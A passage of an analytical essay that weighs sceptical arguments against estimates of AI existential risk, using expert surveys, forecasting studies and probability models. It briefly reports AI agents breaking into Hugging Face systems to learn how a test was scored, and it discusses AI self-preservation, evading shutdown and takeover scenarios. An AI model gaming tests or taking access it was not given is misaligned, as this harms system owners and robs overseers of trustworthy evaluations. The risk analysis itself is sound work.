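MIRI's examples are a little too convenient, because it picked people who turned out to be right. If a thousand inventors say they can fly and one of them can, betting against all of them wins 999 times. The outside view is therefore a good reason to *start* with a low probability. MIRI accepts that strangeness is evidence against an idea, but holds that it matters little once you have heard the arguments. That is good advice for people who can judge the arguments, but anyone who can't has reason to stay wary, since clever arguments for false conclusions are common.

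Cegłowski has a stronger argument when he complains, much as Littman did, that people who think about superintelligence have nothing to test their ideas against. MIRI calls this "a huge problem". It also lists five beliefs and says it would be more sympathetic to Cegłowski if it gave them up. One is that AI could improve itself with a doubling time closer to weeks than to years. People can at least test that belief by measurement, unlike most religious doctrine.

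Resemblance to science fiction is even weaker evidence. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which Szilard read before he thought of the chain reaction, but Wells also wrote about a time machine. People do have reason to distrust vivid stories, which can seem more probable than they are. If a scenario has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance. This applies to detailed accounts of how AI will kill us, but the overall risk can be higher than the risk from any one scenario.

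### Past predictions of doom

Many predictions of disaster have failed. Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and they didn't. Some people who warn about AI also have poor records. The researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out in 2022 that Yudkowsky, at about 20, expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default.

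To infer from past false alarms that AI won't cause a catastrophe, we need to decide which past cases are relevant, a group statisticians call a reference class. The chance of disaster looks close to zero if AI belongs with religious prophecies, but if it belongs with technologies whose own developers warned that they could kill on a vast scale, the obvious comparison is with nuclear weapons, and that warning was correct. The choice of class largely determines the answer, and people can defend either choice only by arguing about AI itself.

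A better version of the argument starts from humanity's long survival. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a chance μ of wiping us out each year, the chance of lasting T years would be

(1 − μ)^T

If the annual risk of extinction from natural causes, μ, were one in 14,000, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be less than one in a million. The annual risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes is therefore almost certainly lower than one in 14,000. But the calculation assumes that the risk stays about the same from year to year. Machines that can write software and carry out plans have existed for only a few years, so humanity's survival over the previous 200,000 years is not evidence about how dangerous they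 are.

The record of failed extinction forecasts is also flawed because nobody could ever observe a success. If people had made a hundred such forecasts and the true chance for each was 10%, anyone still alive to check would find that all hundred had failed. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this selection effect in the safety case for colliders. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues faced it too, and checked their result against the survival of other species. Forecasts of smaller disasters don't have this flaw, and some came true. For example, scientists warned about a pandemic for years before Covid-19.

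Past failures justify caution about confident dates. Klainerman cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Someone who has seen confident predictions fail can reasonably discount a number like that. Less confident forecasts are harder to test. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though he considers the risk from current models low. If AI hasn't killed everyone by 2036, he won't necessarily have been wrong, because an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten.

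### What AI researchers think

The claim that most experts aren't worried at least concerns the right people, and we can check it. The AI Impacts surveys also ask researchers how likely it is that progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the newest results, which date from December 2024. The figures below combine Portfolio's with Kauk's for the 2023 survey and those in the journal version of that survey by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart.

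| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Researchers who gave at least 10% | 38–51%, depending on the wording | 51%, all wordings combined |

The 5% that Bengio cites is therefore out of date. The answers also vary widely. In 2023 the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%, and in the newer survey about a quarter of researchers gave at least 25%.

Whether "most" experts are worried depends on what you ask. In the newer survey, 46% thought that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, but 83% thought the same about the spread of false information. Portfolio also mentions a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible, because a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes.

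AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers to take the newer survey, and only about 10% replied. The roughly 760 who gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance are therefore just 4% of those invited. If everyone else invited thought the risk was negligible, most experts would be unworried. That is very unlikely, but the survey alone can't rule it out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to the framing of the question. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made them seem less credible than they are.

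A median of 5% or 10% shows that concern about extinction isn't confined to a fringe, but we can't use it to determine whether the true risk is 1% or 20%. These researchers know how to build AI, but nobody has practice predicting human extinction. The median also doesn't show how much they disagree, and the choice of summary matters, since the mean is 18%.

Other groups give quite different figures. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, specialists in an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament gave a median estimate near 3% for the chance of extinction from AI this century. Superforecasters gave about 0.4%. Higher probabilities sometimes refer to much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks to each have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by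 2030, but it counted losses of $100 billion as catastrophic, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost.

### Why the experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academics, who made up about 10% of those he emailed. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and tended to agree that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. The other expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation.

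Many respondents knew little about the arguments they were judging. Field found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Scalable oversight refers to ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among respondents who knew about it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

There is little evidence that experts are sceptical of AI risk because they haven't read about it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Many of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship on AI safety, whose members were probably both well read and worried. The most worried people also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

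Field also gave each person a short text at random, such as a passage by Russell about alignment or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction, and then asked the same questions again. Opinions hardly moved, whichever text people read. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's passage should have made more difference. But only 87 people got that far in the survey, and a few minutes' reading may not be enough to change anyone's mind.

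## Sceptical arguments that do lower the estimate

Some sceptics know the case for AI risk well and answer it with claims about how technologies spread, how research gets harder, or what kinds of machine people will build. If those claims are true, the risk is lower. None of them would make it zero, so it matters how much each one should lower an estimate.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society a great deal, but as a tool under human control rather than as something like a new species.

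Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" separates invention, innovation and diffusion, which people often treat as one process. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, and Narayanan gives the example of a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion is slower, because people have to adopt the product and then rearrange their work around it. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most gained little for about forty years, until they redesigned their buildings and jobs to suit electricity. Hospitals and banks have extra reasons to be slow, because their mistakes can do serious harm and regulators supervise them.

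Applied to catastrophe, the argument is roughly:

1. A machine can do catastrophic harm only if it has a lot of power in the world.
2. Machines get that power only from people who deploy them.
3. People deploy machines in high-stakes jobs slowly, after trying them in safer ones.
4. Therefore people will probably have years to find and fix dangerous behaviour.

This is a good argument if its premises are true. A machine that misreads its instructions would probably do so in low-stakes work, such as sorting invoices, long before anyone let it run a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people can control a machine without aligning it perfectly, by limiting its permissions, auditing it and building in automatic cut-offs.

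The adoption figures for 2026 fit the third premise fairly well, although they show AI spreading much faster than electricity did. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that AI adoption among US firms rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

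The second premise is harder to defend. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't a product, and they gained access to other computers by breaking in. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that Hugging Face contained the attack with ordinary security work. But a machine that is good at breaking into computers can gain access without anyone's permission, and so can a criminal who uses one.

The slowest adopters may also be a poor guide to how fast AI's effects will arrive, because a cautious hospital does not delay an AI company that uses its own models to build the next ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that impacts may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. For comparison, infections also rise gradually at the start of an epidemic.

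Narayanan and Kapoor have since made their thesis more conditional. In a September 2025 companion guide, they explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Two months later they published a list of points on which they and the *AI 2027* team agreed, including that alignment is unsolved and that strong AGI wouldn't be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it soon. So their argument mostly reassures people who already doubt that strong AGI is close. Someone who expects it in the early 2030s can accept nearly everything they say about hospitals and factories and still be worried.

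### Limits to self-improvement

"Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (Thorstad, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. Good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. A process can go only as fast as its slowest step. And multiplying the computing power behind a program usually improves its performance by much less. The paper's best-known evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

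Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion by themselves. Suppose AIs do all the research, and each doubling of their ability doubles the research they get done. Suppose also that each new doubling needs k times as much research as the one before. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × k / 2

If k is 3 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 18 and 27, so progress slows. If k is 2, every doubling takes 12 months. If k is 1.5, the first three take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, though physical limits would stop them sooner. Thorstad therefore needs k to be above 2, not just above 1.

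The history of chips supports the sceptic less than one might expect. Chip density doubled roughly 20 times over the decades that Bloom and colleagues studied, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore needed only about 15% more research than the last, which makes k about 1.15. The sceptic's better argument, about the other half of the model, is that twice as many transistors don't make an AI twice as good at research. Doubling the input may therefore increase research output by much less than a factor of two. Nobody has measured this well for AI.

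Bottlenecks matter more at the moment. If AI does a share p of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − p).

| Share of AI research that AI does instantly | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company's own models made these ratings, and people still supervise the work. The first row is only a rough guide, because AI doesn't instantly finish the work it leads and also helps with the other 74%, but it shows why AI can lead a quarter of a company's research without setting off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in the same month that the feedback loops aren't yet self-sustaining.

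The table also shows how a sceptic could be right for years and then quickly become wrong. Going from 0% to 50% automation only doubles the speed, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. In the sceptics' favour, Grace points out that technology has always helped to improve technology, so finding a feedback loop doesn't show how fast the loop is. Anyone who predicts an explosion has to show that people won't remain necessary for the last few per cent of the work, such as choosing research directions or waiting for experiments to finish.

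If Thorstad is right, people will have more time to notice and fix problems, which is a good reason to lower the estimate. Some risk remains, however, because a catastrophe doesn't require an intelligence explosion. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes a future in which millions of AIs, none much cleverer than a person, control weapons and large parts of the economy. The paper calls this route to danger "supernumerosity".

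### Grace's gaps in the case for AI risk

The standard case for AI risk tends to assume a machine that will take any opportunity to advance its goal. Grace replies that useful machines needn't be like this. An ordinary thermostat pursues a goal in a weak sense, and a better one might also open the windows. Only the most extreme version would buy up research and build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Customers want machines that get things done without unpleasant surprises. Employers similarly tend to prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

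An AI's goals can also be short-term. A player who only wants to win her current timed chess game has no reason to gather resources for later. Grace notes that people rarely plan a century ahead, so companies may see little profit in training machines to do so.

Part of this argument looks weaker four years later. One of the futures Grace imagined in 2022 had customers mostly wanting systems that turn an input into an output, like the image generator DALL-E, but companies now sell agents that work towards a result for hours. She also said that a machine built out of reflexes wouldn't find "new and strange routes" to its goal, but agents have since broken into Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored, which is a strange way to try to pass it. Their goal was also short-term. A short-term goal limits what a machine would gain from ruling the world, but not the damage it could do while pursuing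 that goal. Cheating on a test is far less extreme than building Grace's mining empire, though, and her argument still counts against the view that every capable machine would end up building one.

She also doubts that being cleverer than a person brings enough power to defeat humanity. In her example, Alice, a Stone Age genius, might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean because he benefits from what millions of people have discovered and shared. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of someone as brilliant as John von Neumann. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann therefore shouldn't be able to build better weapons than a whole society can.

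This argument works well against a scenario in which one genius machine takes over from a laboratory, but less well against one with many copies of a machine that has read most of what people have written. Grace's own best guess is that AIs will be better than us at absorbing information and at coordinating. She also argues that people will have AI tools too, so we should compare an independent AI with a person using equally good AI. A commenter on her essay answers that once AI can do the person's share of the work better than the person can, two AIs will beat a person working with one AI.

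Her most original objection replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals that don't match human values, can do things that no individual can, and seek power. By the same reasoning they should have destroyed us, yet people can more or less control the problems they cause.

The best reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order, leak a memo or go home at night, and that a company can't copy its best engineer a million times. Grace expects this reply and says the argument for AI risk then has to mention those differences. She is right, and this makes the argument harder to defend, because it now needs evidence that AIs will escape the checks that restrain companies. Someone who believes that AIs will depend on human workers and owners for a long time should lower their estimate considerably. Grace concludes that existential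 risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Multiplying the steps to disaster

We can use Carlsmith's six premises to combine these arguments and see how they change an overall estimate. In 2021 he gave each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Building the relevant systems is possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
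| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This scales to the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** |

By 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10%.

Yudkowsky thinks that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages tends to produce estimates that are too low, and calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican nominee. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, or roughly 2% overall. But a candidate who had survived five stages would be stronger than he had looked in August, so the later figures should have been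 much higher.

People find it hard to assume that a premise they doubt is true when they estimate the next one. They also avoid probabilities close to 100%. These small errors multiply, so six premises at 80% give 26%, while six at 90% give 53%. Anyone can therefore make a conclusion look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Carlsmith's list also leaves out misuse. These problems don't show that his numbers are too low, and splitting a question up does expose the weak steps.

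### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues turn the calculation round. They ask how humanity might survive, and find four main ways:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to destroy us.
- Cultural plateau: people ban the research.
- Alignment: very powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy us.
- Oversight: some of it would destroy us, but people reliably detect and disable it.

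Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. If s₁ to s₄ are the chances of success, each assuming that the earlier ways have failed, then

risk = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

At 50% each, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

| Confidence in each way of surviving | Risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 66% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 68.4% | 1% |
| 82.2% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.01% |

A risk below 1% requires a little more than 68% confidence in each of the four. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5% and that 90% confidence in all four is too optimistic. They may be right about 90%, but 70% confidence in each gives a risk of 0.8%, and their objections don't obviously rule out 70%. They also point out that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% still needs 75% for alignment and oversight together to bring the risk down to 5%. They call these "quite strong attitudes",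 but 50% for alignment and 50% for oversight are enough to reach 75%.

Two of the paper's figures are wrong. A "hesitant pessimist" who gives each way of surviving a probability between 5% and 25% should get a risk between 32% and 81%, not between 24% and 81%. The paper also claims that the strong optimist rates our chance of survival 6,561 times higher than the pessimist does. In fact, the pessimist rates our chance of destruction 6,561 times higher than the optimist does, and their estimates of our chance of survival, 34% and 99.99%, differ by a factor of about three.

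The time period matters more than either slip. Cappelen and colleagues consider survival over a few thousand years, and they count a drastic loss of human autonomy as failing to survive. Their 6.25% therefore can't be compared with Carlsmith's figure for the period up to 2070.

Several of their objections depend on this long period. They accept that a shortage of training data or the need for a new design might delay AI for decades, but doubt that either would delay it for millennia. A ban would have to last just as long, although every country would be tempted to break it. Accidents might persuade people to impose a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned them.

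Long time spans weaken the case for oversight most, because small risks add up. If oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, the chance of at least one such failure is 63% over a thousand years but only 9.5% over a century. Cappelen and colleagues also expect developers to use any gain in safety to build something more powerful, which could happen within a few years.

Alignment requires less than people often think, because an AI that simply ignored us would be enough. But Cappelen and colleagues point out that companies would keep developing AI until they had one that worked for them, and that AIs working for rival companies would come into conflict with people. In a published reply defending alignment, Rory Svarc argues that conflict needn't mean destruction, because countries have conflicting goals and most of them survive. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries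 deter one another because they are roughly equal in strength, whereas people may have no way to deter a superintelligence. They add that none of their objections proves that alignment will fail.

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, points out that the survival method overstates the risk if its list leaves out a way to survive. He suggests one such possibility, a world with many superhuman AIs in which the aligned ones might restrain the others. Adding this at a probability of 50% would halve the 6.25% estimate. Dung therefore treats the survival method's estimate as an upper bound and the estimate from the traditional method, which lists routes to disaster, as a lower bound. He recommends using both methods.

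Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle, but doubt that they have missed much. Their figure is an upper bound only if the four estimates are right, and people can also make errors that leave the figure too low. The estimate for oversight comes last, so it has to assume that the AI is already very powerful and misaligned. Someone who pictures today's chatbots instead will be too hopeful about oversight.

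*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives another reason to prefer a range. Suppose you know that at least one side of a six-sided die has a star, and at most four do. The chance of rolling a star is then between 1/6 and 4/6, and any single number would hide how little you know.

The survival method makes it easy to calculate how much a sceptical argument should lower the estimate. Cappelen and colleagues describe an "alignment fan" who gives technical plateau a probability of 10%, cultural plateau 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%, which makes the risk 21.6%. Suppose Thorstad persuades her to raise technical plateau to 20%, Grace to raise alignment to 65%, and Narayanan and Kapoor to raise oversight to 60%. Her estimate falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.4, or about 9%. These increases are invented, and somebody else might find the arguments more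 or less convincing. But in this example three moderate changes more than halve the risk, though no single argument is decisive.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes an attempt to see whether long discussion would bring the two sides of the debate closer together. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists worried about AI for eight weeks of reading, forecasting and debate. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Afterwards each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

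| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

"Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The gap hardly closed, and the debate may not have caused the small change that did occur. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention after the release of GPT-4.

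The sceptics and the worried group didn't disagree much about whether powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88%. Events before 2030 didn't explain much of their disagreement about risk either. One of the best questions they found for narrowing it was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to shrink the gap between the groups' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

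The two groups disagreed mainly about what happens after powerful AI arrives. They differed on how long AI would take to far surpass people in everything that matters, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

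The two groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low wellbeing. So the sceptics didn't think advanced AI was harmless. They mostly thought that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group's starting point was the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

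The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. Several found their own risk estimates uncomfortably high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".
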